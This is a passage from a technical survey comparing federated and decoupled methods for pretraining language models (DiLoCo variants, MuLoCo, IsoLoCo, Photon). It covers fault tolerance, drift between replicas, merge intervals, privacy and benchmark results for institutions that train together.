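To test resilience, the team simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average. With 1.2 million chips, one fails about every 26 seconds. The next table gives goodput, the share of the cluster's time that goes into useful training steps. Elastic data-parallel training drops the affected group of chips, but the whole cluster pauses to reorganise before continuing. With several learners, only the affected learner pauses.

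| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Data-parallel, elastic | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 learners | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| 4 learners | 96% | 82% | 73% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

The failures came from simulated chips, but the researchers replayed them while training real models on a few thousand chips. They trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens with failures at the rate for 1.2 million chips. With eight learners, the model averaged 69.8% on seven text benchmarks and 58.6% on seven vision benchmarks. With elastic data-parallel training, it averaged 69.7% and 59.4%.

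| Model | Tokens | Text, data-parallel | Text, 8 learners | Vision, data-parallel | Vision, 8 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

The text scores were about equal, but the decoupled models scored lower on vision at all three sizes. After longer training, on 1.3 trillion tokens, the smallest decoupled model led by 64.9 to 64.5 on text and 52.1 to 50.6 on vision. Training with sixteen learners gave slightly worse results overall than training with eight.

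The test closest to a group of unequal institutions trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens, using four learners on each of two types of Google's TPU chips. The slowest learners were 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added a further 10% of random variation in speed.

| Quorum | Grace window | Goodput | Text | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | off | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
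| 1 of 8 | off | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| 1 of 8 | on | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

With a quorum of one and no grace window, the syncer usually merged a single learner's fragment at a time. The chips stayed busy, but the model was much worse. A short grace window restored the quality without idling any chips.

A learner that returns after a long absence copies the weights and AdamW averages of a healthy learner, stores the updates that arrive during the copy, and applies them afterward. For the four silos, this copy would be 42 GB and take a little over two minutes at 2.5 Gbit/s. The same procedure lets a run use idle machines temporarily. When the team quadrupled the number of learners for part of a run, training finished in 62% of the usual time, compared with 80% for data-parallel training with the same extra chips.

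Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight learners spread across four regions of the United States, using whatever bandwidth was available. Training ran at about the same speed as in one data centre, while data-parallel training over the same links was more than ten times slower. The team reported speed for this run, but no benchmark scores.

### Very unequal silos

Differences between institutions can be much larger than 18%. *HeLoCo* (Al Asif, Diem and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on five workers whose steps took between 0.74 and 7.5 seconds. The server applied each update on arrival. The fastest worker supplied 58% of all updates. The two slowest together supplied 12%, and their updates were based on a model about 15 updates old. HeLoCo compares each late update with the outer momentum, one weight matrix at a time, and shrinks the part that points the opposite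 way. When each worker trained on a different language, the final loss was 7.91, against 8.29 for DiLoCo's outer optimiser without correction. Both losses are far above the 2 to 3 of the other models in this section, so the experiment covers only the start of training.

A simpler remedy is to let slow silos take fewer local steps. In the four-silo example, the silo with 1.25-second steps would take 400 steps while the others took 500, and all would finish together. Al Asif and colleagues found that this evened out the workers' contributions, to between 19% and 22% each, but did not consistently improve the loss. Fewer steps can also make up for a slow link. In *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026), one worker had 10% or 20% of the others' bandwidth. It trained for fewer steps and exchanged updates with one or two random partners, and the group reached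 a given loss sooner than with DiLoCo.

### What suits separate institutions

Google's largest tests had one owner, one control system and one pool of text, so when the syncer left out a slow learner, the run lost computing time but no particular kind of data. If the slow silo is the only cancer hospital in the group, leaving it out also removes cancer text from that merge. Weighting by tokens favours the institutions with the most chips, whether or not their text is the most useful.

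Privacy rules out some of the settings that worked best. With a quorum of one, the shared model can change by a single institution's update alone, and the others could work out that update by comparing successive versions. Secure aggregation would not help, because it can hide an update only by combining it with at least one other. If an institution drops out after the others have added their masks, the masks it shared with them no longer cancel, and the server needs an extra step to remove them. Pairwise gossip also exposes each partner's numbers to the other, and the recovery procedure sends one institution's weights and optimiser state directly to another. A returning institution could download the shared weights from the server instead, but it would have to rebuild its AdamW averages.

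Streaming DiLoCo is a reasonable choice for two similar sites with a good link, but it still requires all silos to stay synchronized. For a larger group that must use a server, the best approach is probably to average the full model in the background, give slower silos fewer local steps, and require only a quorum of most members. In the four-silo example, the exchange takes 358 seconds of a 500-second round, so the server could wait up to 142 seconds for a late silo without stopping the others. None of these studies tested that combination. Public supercomputers need a method that tolerates even more absences, because jobs at different sites start and end at different times.

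## How much quality is lost when everything else is equal, and why?

Long intervals between merges, compressed payloads and background exchanges all leave the replicas to train separately for a while, so they all depend on how much separate training harms the model. A fair comparison of federated and central training uses the same model, the same amount of text and well-chosen settings for both. The original DiLoCo experiments did not meet this standard, because their central baseline wasted much of its text on oversized batches. In later experiments that do, two to eight replicas merging every 30 steps reach a final loss between slightly lower and about 4% higher than that of central training. The penalty grows with the number of replicas and shrinks as models get larger.

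### How drift raises the loss

Noise in the silos' gradients does not by itself reduce quality. Suppose a model has one parameter *w* and its loss on the whole corpus is *w*²/2, so its true gradient is *w*. Silos A and B both start at *w* = 10 with a learning rate of 0.1. Each sees only a small batch, so its gradient is *w* plus an error. In the first step A's error is +4 and B's is −4, which takes A to 10 − 0.1 × 14 = 8.6 and B to 10 − 0.1 × 6 = 9.4. In the second step the errors are +2 and 0, so A reaches 7.54 and B reaches 8.46, and their average is 8.00. Central training averages the two gradients at every step, so it moves to 9 and then to 9 − 0.1 × (9 + 1) = 8.00. The results match even though the replicas drifted 0.92 apart, because the gradient is linear in *w*, so the average of the gradients at two points equals the gradient at their average.

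Real batches also differ in how steeply their gradients change with the parameters. Suppose that a batch's gradient is either 0 or 2*w*, with equal probability, which still averages to *w*. With a learning rate of 0.25, a flat batch leaves *w* unchanged and a steep one halves it. If A draws two steep batches in a row while B draws two flat ones, A goes from 10 to 5 to 2.5 and B stays at 10, for an average of 6.25. Central training uses one batch of each kind at every step and reaches 5.625. If each silo draws one of each kind, in opposite order, both end at 5, which is better than 5.625. The two outcomes average out to 5.625, so merged replicas match central training on average, but with more scatter. Since the loss grows with the square of *w*, a bad outcome raises the loss more than a good one lowers it.

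The extra loss grows with the synchronisation interval. The next table gives the expected loss after one round in this example, compared with central training on the same batches.

| Local steps before merging (H) | Extra expected loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 20 | 56% |

The example exaggerates, because batches of hundreds of thousands of tokens resemble one another far more than these do. The mechanism is real, though. Agarwala (2026), in *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers*, worked it out for linear regression with very many parameters, using plain gradient steps in the silos and a plain outer step without momentum. The noise after a round is a sum of terms, one for each number *s* of steps whose noise compounds, as it did when A drew two steep batches in a row. If M replicas share a fixed total batch B, the size of each term is proportional to

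α² η^(2*s*) × M^(*s*−1) / B^*s*

where η is the inner learning rate and α the outer one. For *s* = 1, M drops out, so noise from single steps averages away just as it does in central training. Compounded noise does not. Going from two to eight replicas makes the two-step term four times as large and the three-step term 16 times as large.

The formula also suggests that dividing the inner learning rate by √M and multiplying the outer one by √M would partly fix the problem, because every noise term would then have the size it has with a single replica. Four silos would halve their inner rate and double their outer one. In Agarwala's simulations, this kept the training curves close together for moderate numbers of replicas but failed for large numbers or high learning rates. The rule gives another reason why the best outer learning rate rises with M in practice, but its inner rate fits the evidence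 less well. Charles and colleagues fitted power laws to their tuned runs, in which going from one replica to eight raised the best inner learning rate by a factor of 1.8 while the best total batch doubled. The rule would have lowered the inner rate by a factor of 2.8. The difference may be due to their silos using AdamW, which rescales every gradient.

An older line of theory gives a worst-case bound on the loss. Khaled and colleagues quote it for FedAvg with plain gradient steps, on losses with a single valley and data that every silo samples alike. Two of the bound's three terms are the same as for central training. The remaining one, the drift term, exists only because the silos take several steps alone. If the total batch and the total number of steps T stay fixed, it simplifies to

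drift term ∝ (H × M)^(1/3) / T^(2/3)

The drift term doubles if the interval is eight times as long or if there are eight times as many replicas. It shrinks as the run gets longer.

### What the outer optimiser has to work with

The outer optimiser treats the silos' average movement as a gradient, although in general no function has that gradient. Suppose a model has two parameters, *x* and *y*. In a true gradient, the *x* entry changes with *y* at the same rate as the *y* entry changes with *x*, because both rates are the same second derivative. Now let a silo take two steps. The first step halves *x* and leaves *y* alone. The second replaces *x* with 0.5*x* − 0.2*y* and *y* with 0.5*y* − 0.2*x*. Each is a proper gradient step on some batch. Together they take *x* to 0.25*x* − 0.2*y* and *y* to 0.5*y* − 0.1*x*, so the outer gradient is

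(0.75*x* + 0.2*y*, 0.1*x* + 0.5*y*)

Its *x* entry changes by 0.2 for each unit of *y*, but its *y* entry changes by 0.1 for each unit of *x*. Two steps with different curvature are enough to break the symmetry, and in real training the curvature differs at every step because the batch and the model change. So there is no hidden loss that the outer step is sure to reduce, and the usual guarantees for momentum don't apply.

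Simplified models can still explain why outer momentum helps. In Agarwala's noise-free model, training proceeds separately in each direction of parameter space, and the outer optimiser's behaviour in each direction depends only on the share of the remaining error that one round removes. That share is close to 1 in steep directions and close to 0 in shallow ones. Momentum speeds up progress in shallow directions by adding up small, consistent movements. In steep directions it does harm, because it keeps moving the parameters after the silos have reached the minimum. With ordinary momentum and μ = 0.9, the error in a direction that the silos solve completely in every round still shrinks only to √0.9, or 95%, from one round to the next. With Nesterov momentum and DiLoCo's α = 0.7, the formula gives √(0.9 × 0.3), or 52%, and with α = 1 the error disappears. The damping gets worse when intervals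 are long, because momentum can then undo more progress in each round, so Nesterov momentum suits long intervals. Khaled and colleagues also proved that accelerating the outer step in this way makes the drift term shrink faster with the number of rounds than plain averaging does.

### Central training and DiLoCo on the same token budget

The largest controlled comparison comes from Charles and colleagues, who trained models of nine sizes, from 35 million to 10 billion parameters, on C4. At each size, central training and DiLoCo had the same token budget, generally 20 tokens per parameter, or 48 billion tokens for the 2.4-billion-parameter model and 200 billion for the largest. Both used AdamW. For every size up to 2.4 billion, the researchers searched learning rates and batch sizes separately for each method, widening the grid until the best value was no longer at its edge. For DiLoCo they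 also searched the outer learning rate. Replicas merged every 30 steps and split the total batch equally.

The next table gives the change in evaluation loss compared with central training. Negative numbers favour DiLoCo.

| Model | Central loss | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | 2.950 | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
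| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |

The same gap looks smaller as a percentage of loss than as a percentage of perplexity. With eight replicas, perplexity was about 15% higher at 35 million parameters and 2.5% higher at 2.4 billion. With four replicas and 10 billion parameters, it was 0.6% higher.

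The gap shrinks steadily as models grow to 2.4 billion parameters, the range in which the team tuned everything. Beyond that size, the trend is less clear. With four replicas, the gap stays at 0.3% from 2.4 billion to 10 billion parameters, whereas the power laws fitted to the smaller models predict that four replicas should match central training at around 4 billion and beat it at 10 billion.

The results at 4 and 10 billion parameters are less certain than those for smaller models, because the team did not tune these models and took their settings from the power laws. The team fit the laws in two ways for DiLoCo but only one way for central training. At 10 billion parameters, switching between the two fits moved the loss of single-replica DiLoCo from 2.086 to 2.103, a change almost three times as large as the gap between four replicas and central training. DiLoCo with two replicas beat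 central training under both fits. The safest conclusion is that two to four replicas roughly tie with central training at this size.

Batch size partly explains why DiLoCo looked better in earlier comparisons. Central training's loss rises quickly as the batch grows, while DiLoCo's is much less sensitive. As the batch grows further, central training does worse than DiLoCo with two replicas, then four, and eventually eight. The table compares each method at its own best batch size, which is larger for DiLoCo. Each new silo brings its own chips, so a federation would naturally increase the total batch in proportion to M. With a fixed token budget, eight times the batch means an eighth of the steps, but in the fitted power laws the best total batch only doubles between one replica and eight. Eight silos that all run full-sized batches will therefore finish quickly but lose some quality.

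The token budget matters less. Charles and colleagues repeated the comparison on Dolma, a larger text dataset, with 4 and 16 times as many tokens per parameter. They used up to four replicas and kept the old settings, and the methods' relative positions did not change.

### Why one replica beats central training

DiLoCo with a single replica saves no communication, but it beat central training in the 2023 experiments and did so again at every size in the table. Agarwala proved that periodic outer steps, even without momentum, can make training converge faster than plain gradient descent at its best learning rate. This works by lowering the inner learning rate and raising the outer one above 1 while keeping their product the same. Central training has only one learning rate to balance fast progress against noise, and the outer step adds a separate control.

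Single-replica DiLoCo is arguably the right baseline for measuring how much quality is lost by splitting up the training, because a group that trains in one place can also take outer steps with no extra overhead. Against that baseline, eight replicas are 1.5% worse at 2.4 billion parameters instead of 1.1%, and four replicas are 0.5% worse at 10 billion instead of 0.3%. Two replicas no longer beat the baseline at any model size, and their best result is a tie at 10 billion parameters. The improvement from the outer step offsets the damage from drift, and with two replicas these effects are about the same size.

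### Adding replicas

In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) independently ran a similar comparison on different text with up to 128 replicas. They again used 20 tokens per parameter and an interval of 30 steps, and held the total batch fixed at each model size. Central training reached a loss of 2.881 with 178 million parameters and 2.633 with 512 million.

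| Replicas | 178 million parameters | 512 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4% | −0.1% |
| 2 | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| 4 | +1.0% | +0.8% |
| 8 | +2.4% | +1.6% |
| 16 | +4.3% | +2.8% |
| 32 | +6.8% | +5.1% |
| 64 | +10.9% | +8.7% |
| 128 | +16.5% | not run |

The figures for four and eight replicas are within about 0.1 percentage points of what Charles and colleagues measured at similar sizes. Such close agreement between two groups using different code and data is rare in this field, and it makes the quality loss for a small federation the best-established number in this section. The 128-replica case at the far end of the table is extreme. Each replica processes only two passages of 2,048 tokens per step, so its gradients are very noisy.

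Some of these results depend on tuning. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues increased the number of replicas from 2 to 16 on a 134-million-parameter model, again with an interval of 30 and a fixed total batch, and left all other settings unchanged. DiLoCo's loss rose 6.9%, from 2.941 to 3.143. In the tuned runs of Horoi and colleagues, on a slightly larger model, it rose 4.3% over the same range. A federation that copies its settings from a two-site trial should expect to lose more quality than the tables show when further sites join.

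### Longer intervals

An interval of 30 steps is short for institutions. At that interval, the four silos in the running example, with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 67-second exchange, would spend 69% of their time waiting. They need either strong compression or intervals of hundreds of steps, for which there is less evidence and the results are less consistent.

When Charles and colleagues varied the interval between merges from 1 to 300 steps, merging at every step gave the worst loss, possibly because they kept the inner learning rate and batch size that suited 30 steps. From 5 steps upward, the loss rose slowly with the interval. It rose less for larger models and for a single replica, which has no other replicas to drift from.

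Horoi and colleagues retuned DiLoCo for each interval, with eight replicas and 178 million parameters.

| Steps between synchronisations (H) | Loss | Above central training | Perplexity above central training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.950 | 0.069 | 7% |
| 60 | 2.957 | 0.076 | 8% |
| 120 | 2.976 | 0.095 | 10% |
| 240 | 3.008 | 0.127 | 14% |

Lengthening the interval between merges eightfold made the gap 1.8 times as large, close to the doubling that the bound's drift term predicts. Going from 8 to 64 replicas made it 4.6 times as large, which is more than the bound predicts. The bound describes a worst case for plain gradient steps on simple problems, so its close match for the interval may be a coincidence. Still, the measurements suggest that a group with a fixed total batch loses less quality by merging half as often than by splitting the work among twice as many silos.

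Charles and colleagues found that larger models tolerate long intervals between synchronizations better, but Koneputugodage and colleagues concluded the opposite. In their experiments, an interval of 1,000 steps had only a small effect on a model with 160 million parameters but noticeably reduced quality at 600 million and 1.5 billion. At 1.5 billion parameters, DiLoCo's perplexity rose 22%, from 18.65 with an interval of 100 steps to 22.67 with 500. In a variant of the method that never blocks, the distance between the predictions of the most divergent replicas, which is 0 when predictions are identical, also rose from 0.34 at 100 steps to 0.42 at 500 and 0.49 at 1,000.

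Differences in design probably account for much of the conflict. The 1.5-billion-parameter runs used 10 billion tokens, about 7 per parameter, which is a third of the budget in the scaling study. A short run has few merges when the interval is long, and drift hurts quality more when little training remains to correct it. The small model was also trained on a different, narrower text collection than the larger ones, so size was not the only difference. Neither group tested the case that matters most for institutions, an interval of 500 steps on a multi-billion-parameter model with a full budget and tuned settings. The small-model evidence is not reassuring, since AutoLoCo's tests found DiLoCo's perplexity at an interval of 500 to be about 8% higher than that of data-parallel training.

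All of these experiments split the text randomly among the replicas, so they don't measure the extra drift that differences between institutions' data would cause.

### What averaging destroys, and how the inner optimiser matters

Drift does damage when the silos' updates are merged, because averaging weakens the directions the silos don't share. The update to a weight matrix breaks down into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. If silo A's update has strength 1 in one direction and silo B's has strength 1 in another, their average has strength 0.5 in each. If both updates had strength 1 in the same direction, the average would keep the full strength of 1.

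In *MuLoCo*, Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 416-million-parameter model centrally, saved it at several points, and continued from each point for 30 steps with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 replicas, keeping the total batch the same. As the number of replicas grew, the direction of the outer gradient differed more from that of the single-replica one. Averaging also sharply reduced the strength of the AdamW replicas' updates, and the reduction was larger with more replicas.

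They did the same with Muon, which evens out an update's strength across directions. Muon's outer gradients stayed closer to the single-replica one at every number of replicas, and they lost much less strength in the merge. To explain this, Thérien and colleagues prove that a merged update's total strength depends on the length of each local step and how well that step lines up with the final direction. AdamW's steps vary erratically in length from one replica to another, so some count for too much, while Muon's steps all have nearly the same length. Thérien and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements fit this explanation but do not prove it, because the experiment did not vary alignment while holding everything else fixed.

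MuLoCo is DiLoCo with Muon as the inner optimiser. It sends the same payload as DiLoCo, Muon adds less than 1% to the training time, and each silo needs memory for three times the size of the parameters instead of four. On the 416-million-parameter model, central training reached a loss of 2.686 with AdamW and 2.642 with Muon. MuLoCo and DiLoCo each beat central training with the same inner optimiser when using one or two replicas, but both fell behind from four replicas on, DiLoCo faster. MuLoCo's advantage over DiLoCo stayed about the same for synchronisation intervals from 15 to 240 steps. In tests by Horoi and colleagues, who included two members of the MuLoCo team, MuLoCo's loss was more than 2% below DiLoCo's with eight replicas and 178 million parameters. That difference is nearly as large as DiLoCo's gap to central training with AdamW, though central training would also do better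 with Muon.

The evidence for Muon's advantage is weaker at the largest size. Thérien and colleagues trained models with 15 billion parameters on 305 billion tokens, using settings extrapolated from smaller models. With 16 replicas, DiLoCo's loss was 1.0% above that of central AdamW training, while MuLoCo's was 2.8% above that of central Muon training. MuLoCo's loss was also higher in absolute terms, at 1.917 against 1.906 for DiLoCo. Nobody has yet demonstrated Muon's advantage at this scale, but the result does not show that it disappears, because MuLoCo ran with a larger batch, which shortens training and may have reduced its quality.

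Their scaling runs also qualify the finding that DiLoCo improves steadily with model size. With 16 replicas, the gap to central training shrank for both inner optimisers as models grew from 150 million to 3.1 billion parameters. With fewer replicas, the trend was inconsistent. They list several possible reasons for the discrepancy, including different training text and their tuning of the outer momentum, which Charles and colleagues kept at 0.9.

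Silos can also repair the merged update after averaging it. Horoi and colleagues noticed that DiLoCo's merge has the same form as model merging, a technique for combining several fine-tuned versions of one model. Merged models are known to interfere with one another, and the interference gets worse with more models and longer fine-tuning, just as DiLoCo gets worse with more replicas and longer intervals between merges. The team tried five merging methods in place of plain averaging. Two that drop entries from each update did not help, and dropping more entries made the results worse. The best method averages the updates, breaks each matrix into its directions, and sets the strength of every direction to the mean of the original strengths.

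Combined with Nesterov momentum, this method, IsoLoCo, reached a loss of 2.889 with eight replicas and 178 million parameters, compared with 2.950 for DiLoCo and 2.881 for central training. With 128 replicas it cut the gap from 16.5% to 9.7%. It adds no traffic, because every silo can make the same correction to the same average. Most of the gain comes from weakening the strongest directions. Capping them at the mean gave 2.894, while raising only the weak ones gave 2.931. This is consistent with a few oversized AdamW steps dominating the merge. With a single replica, where there is nothing to merge, IsoLoCo still beat DiLoCo, 2.842 against 2.869, so part of its benefit comes from being a better optimiser. The published tests cover only models of up to 1 billion parameters and don't combine IsoLoCo with strong compression, which a federation on slow links may also need.

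### Does a similar loss mean equal ability?

Two models can predict text equally well on average but differ in what they can do. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reports a severe case. The experiments used nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open-source program for every stage of building a chatbot. Nanochat pretrains a model with about 550 million parameters on educational web text, continues training on dialogues and test questions (mid-training), and finishes with supervised fine-tuning on example answers.

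The team compared three versions. The first used central training throughout. The second used DiLoCo throughout, with eight replicas that merged every 100 steps in pretraining and every 30 steps afterwards. The third, a hybrid, took the model that DiLoCo had pretrained and ran the later stages centrally. After pretraining, the DiLoCo model scored 0.179 on CORE, a collection of tests for base models, and the central model scored 0.207. The next table gives the scores after fine-tuning, in per cent.

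| Test | Central | DiLoCo throughout | DiLoCo, then central |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 33.0 | 24.7 | 24.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 43.6 | 24.0 | 24.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 32.0 | 24.3 | 26.0 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 7.4 | 6.1 | 3.7 |

MMLU and ARC are multiple-choice tests, nearly always with four options, so a score near 25% is no better than guessing, and both models pretrained with DiLoCo scored at about that level. The GSM8K and HumanEval scores are less informative because all three models failed almost every problem. The central model solved 12 of HumanEval's 164 problems, and the hybrid solved 6.

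Acker and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo causes "irreversible representation drift". They argue that the replicas' internal representations of text diverge during local steps, and that averaging the replicas gives a model that still predicts words well but has muddled concepts that later training cannot repair. The main evidence is that the hybrid did not recover, even though it was trained centrally in every later stage.

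A simpler explanation for at least part of the failure is that the pretraining run went badly. The DiLoCo model's loss was 0.15 to 0.20 above the central model's. This gap is much larger than the 0.045 that Charles and colleagues measured in their scaling study with 550 million parameters, eight replicas and an interval of 30 steps, although the nanochat team presents it as in line with earlier studies. The nanochat run took its outer learning rate and other settings from the scaling study, but used them with an interval of 100 steps and with Muon alongside AdamW as the inner optimiser, and there is no sign of further tuning. In the scaling study, central training gives a loss 0.15 to 0.20 higher when the model is about half the size and trained on half the text. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different text, but it suggests that the nanochat team fine-tuned a much weaker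 model and found that it stayed weaker.

A weaker model may not fully explain these results, because the CORE score fell only modestly, from 0.207 to 0.179, while scores on three tests fell to the level of guessing. The cause could be damage to the representations or a fault in how the DiLoCo run passed its model to the next stage. A control would help to separate these explanations. If a smaller or shorter centralized run with the same loss as the DiLoCo model also collapsed in fine-tuning, drift would not be to blame. The study has no such control and reports only one run of each version.

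Larger models trained with DiLoCo do not show this damage. The next table gives Thérien and colleagues' results at 15 billion parameters, with accuracy in per cent. The last column is the mean of seven tests, including MMLU.

| Method | Loss | MMLU | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central, AdamW | 1.887 | 57.2 | 66.2 |
| DiLoCo, 1 replica | 1.891 | 59.8 | 66.9 |
| DiLoCo, 16 replicas | 1.906 | 54.2 | 65.7 |
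| Central, Muon | 1.864 | 59.1 | 66.8 |
| MuLoCo, 1 replica | 1.884 | 59.5 | 67.0 |
| MuLoCo, 16 replicas | 1.917 | 57.0 | 65.9 |

With 16 replicas, mean accuracy is within a point of the matching central model's. If local steps scrambled a model's concepts, accuracy should have collapsed here too. However, accuracy on MMLU, which tests knowledge across many school and university subjects, fell by 3 points for DiLoCo and 2 for MuLoCo, while most other test scores barely moved. Small differences in loss also don't reliably predict which model is more accurate. Central training with Muon has the lowest loss, but both single-replica models score slightly higher on average.

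Google's decoupled models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters also roughly matched central training on benchmarks. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports comparable scores from the same team's mixture-of-experts models, which had 2.8 and 3.8 billion active parameters. Each learner could balance the load among the experts only on its own share of the text, which one might expect to worsen drift.

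These results are strong evidence against the general claim that DiLoCo ruins representations. They are less direct evidence on fine-tuning, where the nanochat models failed, because the 15-billion-parameter models answered the test questions without any dialogue training after pretraining. Institutions that pretrain a model together will usually want to adapt it for their own purposes. But none of the controlled comparisons here pretrained two large models to the same loss, one centrally and one with DiLoCo, and then fine-tuned both in the same way.

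## Why did one federated study beat central training and another lose to it?

When Charles and colleagues tuned both methods carefully, federated training across two to four silos reached almost the same loss as central training for models with a few billion parameters. Two groups that trained across real, distant sites found much larger differences, in opposite directions. Sani and colleagues, who built Photon, found that federated training beat central training at every size from 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. Palanciyan and colleagues, who trained across the Snellius, LUMI and Frontier supercomputers almost two years later, found that federated training did clearly worse. Both groups divided C4 among their sites at random, so differences between institutions' data don't explain these results.

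| Study | Model | Silos | Central perplexity | Federated perplexity | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sani and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 8 | 23.2 | 20.1 | −0.14 |
| Sani and colleagues | 3 billion | 4 | 18.2 | 15.7 | −0.15 |
| Sani and colleagues | 7 billion | 4 | 16.6 | 13.8 | −0.18 |
| Palanciyan and colleagues | 0.6 billion | 2 | 28.2 | 37.5 | +0.29 |
| Palanciyan and colleagues | 0.6 billion | 3 | 28.2 | 34.7 | +0.21 |

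The last column is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two perplexities. In the tuned comparisons, this gap was about +0.005 for two replicas at 550 million parameters and +0.007 for four replicas at 4 billion. Photon won at 7 billion parameters by almost 30 times the second figure, and the two-supercomputer run lost by more than 50 times the first. The tuned runs merged every 30 steps, while Photon merged every 500 and the two-supercomputer run every 100. But a longer interval should make federated training worse, so it cannot explain why Photon won.

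### How Photon works

Photon extends Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning. At each silo, a client program sets the batch size and divides the work among the local GPUs to suit the hardware. A separate data source streams text to the client, so an institution with a lot of text but few chips can pair its data with computing power without sharing the text with the whole group.

The merge is plain FedAvg, with an outer learning rate of 1 and no momentum. In the billion-parameter runs, each silo resets its AdamW averages every round, whereas DiLoCo keeps them. Sani and colleagues expected silos to join and leave during training, and a silo that resets every round can miss a round without consequences.

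The 7-billion-parameter model used eight Nvidia H100 GPUs at each of four sites (Utah, Texas, Quebec and Maharashtra) and a server in England. The 3-billion model used four GPUs at each of the same four sites, and the 1.3-billion model used eight silos spread over all five locations. Silos merged every 500 steps.

### What the time saving depends on

At 7 billion parameters, Photon took 95.6 hours and central training took 147.9. These hours and the perplexities above are the same in the 2024 preprint and the version published at the MLSys conference in 2025. A later correction changed only the estimates of how much of each chip's peak speed the runs used.

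The 147.9 hours for central training are an estimate for machines connected by 10 Gbit/s links, not for machines in one building. The estimate combines measured computing speed with the time a ring all-reduce would need over those links at every step. Computing takes 50.7 hours of the total and communication takes 97.2. Photon needs only 0.1 hours for communication but 95.5 hours for computing, 1.9 times as much as central training. Its advantage therefore depends on how slow the links are, and the same formula gives the result for other link speeds.

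| Link speed | Central training over the links | Photon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 Gbit/s | 1,266 hours | 97 hours |
| 2.5 Gbit/s | 440 hours | 96 hours |
| 10 Gbit/s | 148 hours | 96 hours |
| 100 Gbit/s | 60 hours | 96 hours |

Federated and central training tie at a link speed of about 22 Gbit/s. The slowest link in Photon's real ring ran at 0.8 Gbit/s, where the saving would be far larger than reported. But an institution with 32 GPUs in one room would finish central training in about half of Photon's time.

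### Photon's silos read more text

The extra computing hours also matter when comparing the perplexities. In their calculation, Sani and colleagues used speeds of 0.032 batches per second for a silo and 0.12 for the central run at 7 billion parameters. Over the reported hours, that makes about 11,000 steps for each silo and 21,900 for central training. The communication time gives a similar count for central training, since 97.2 hours of exchanges at about 17 seconds each come to 20,800. According to the listed settings, each silo's batch was as large as the whole central batch, 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The four silos together therefore trained on about 92 billion tokens, and the central model on 46 billion.

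| Model | Central steps | Steps per silo | Text read by all silos, relative to central |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 19,600 | 9,500 | 3.9 times |
| 3 billion | 22,900 | 13,000 | 2.3 times |
| 7 billion | 21,900 | 11,000 | 2.0 times |

The reported results have two possible interpretations. The text around the timings describes 95.6 and 147.9 hours as the time each method needed to reach the same perplexity, which would mean federated training needed twice as much text to match central training. Alternatively, the hours belong to the runs that ended at perplexities of 13.8 and 16.6, and the better model was trained on twice as much text. Neither interpretation shows that federated training produces a better model from the same text.

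The central baseline may also have been at a disadvantage because it stopped partway through its learning-rate schedule. The rate was set to fall gradually over 63,900 steps, enough for about 20 tokens per parameter, but the run implied by the timings covered only a third of them and ended with the rate at roughly three-quarters of its peak. A rate that high leaves noise in the weights, which a central run normally removes later as the rate drops. Averaging four replicas removes some of this noise immediately. In a later 13-billion-parameter run, which also synchronised the optimiser states, Sani and colleagues saw performance jump at each merge. Averaging could therefore have given Photon's model a benefit that the central model would have gained only later in its schedule. Measuring how much of the gap this explains would require a central run that finished its schedule.

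The Photon models are weak by other measures too. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 26.3% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, and 52.4% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a passage. The published benchmarks compare Photon's three models with one another but not with the centrally trained models, so we can't tell from them which method produced the more capable model.

### Photon against DiLoCo

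Sani and colleagues also reported that Photon trains twice as fast as DiLoCo. They trained a 125-million-parameter model with batches of 32 sequences per silo on about 2.3 billion tokens. That is much closer to the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter than DiLoCo's original experiments, which used hundreds of billions of tokens. With four silos, Photon reached a perplexity of 42 in 5,144 seconds and 35 in 9,516 seconds, while DiLoCo took 10,545 and 19,033 seconds to reach the same perplexities.

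DiLoCo ran with an outer learning rate of 0.1, a seventh of the standard 0.7. Sani and colleagues had tried 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the higher rates learned faster at first but then diverged. The rate of 0.1 makes DiLoCo start slowly. With a momentum of 0.9, and if the silos moved by the same amount every round, the outer step in round *n* would cover

1 − 0.9^(*n*+1)

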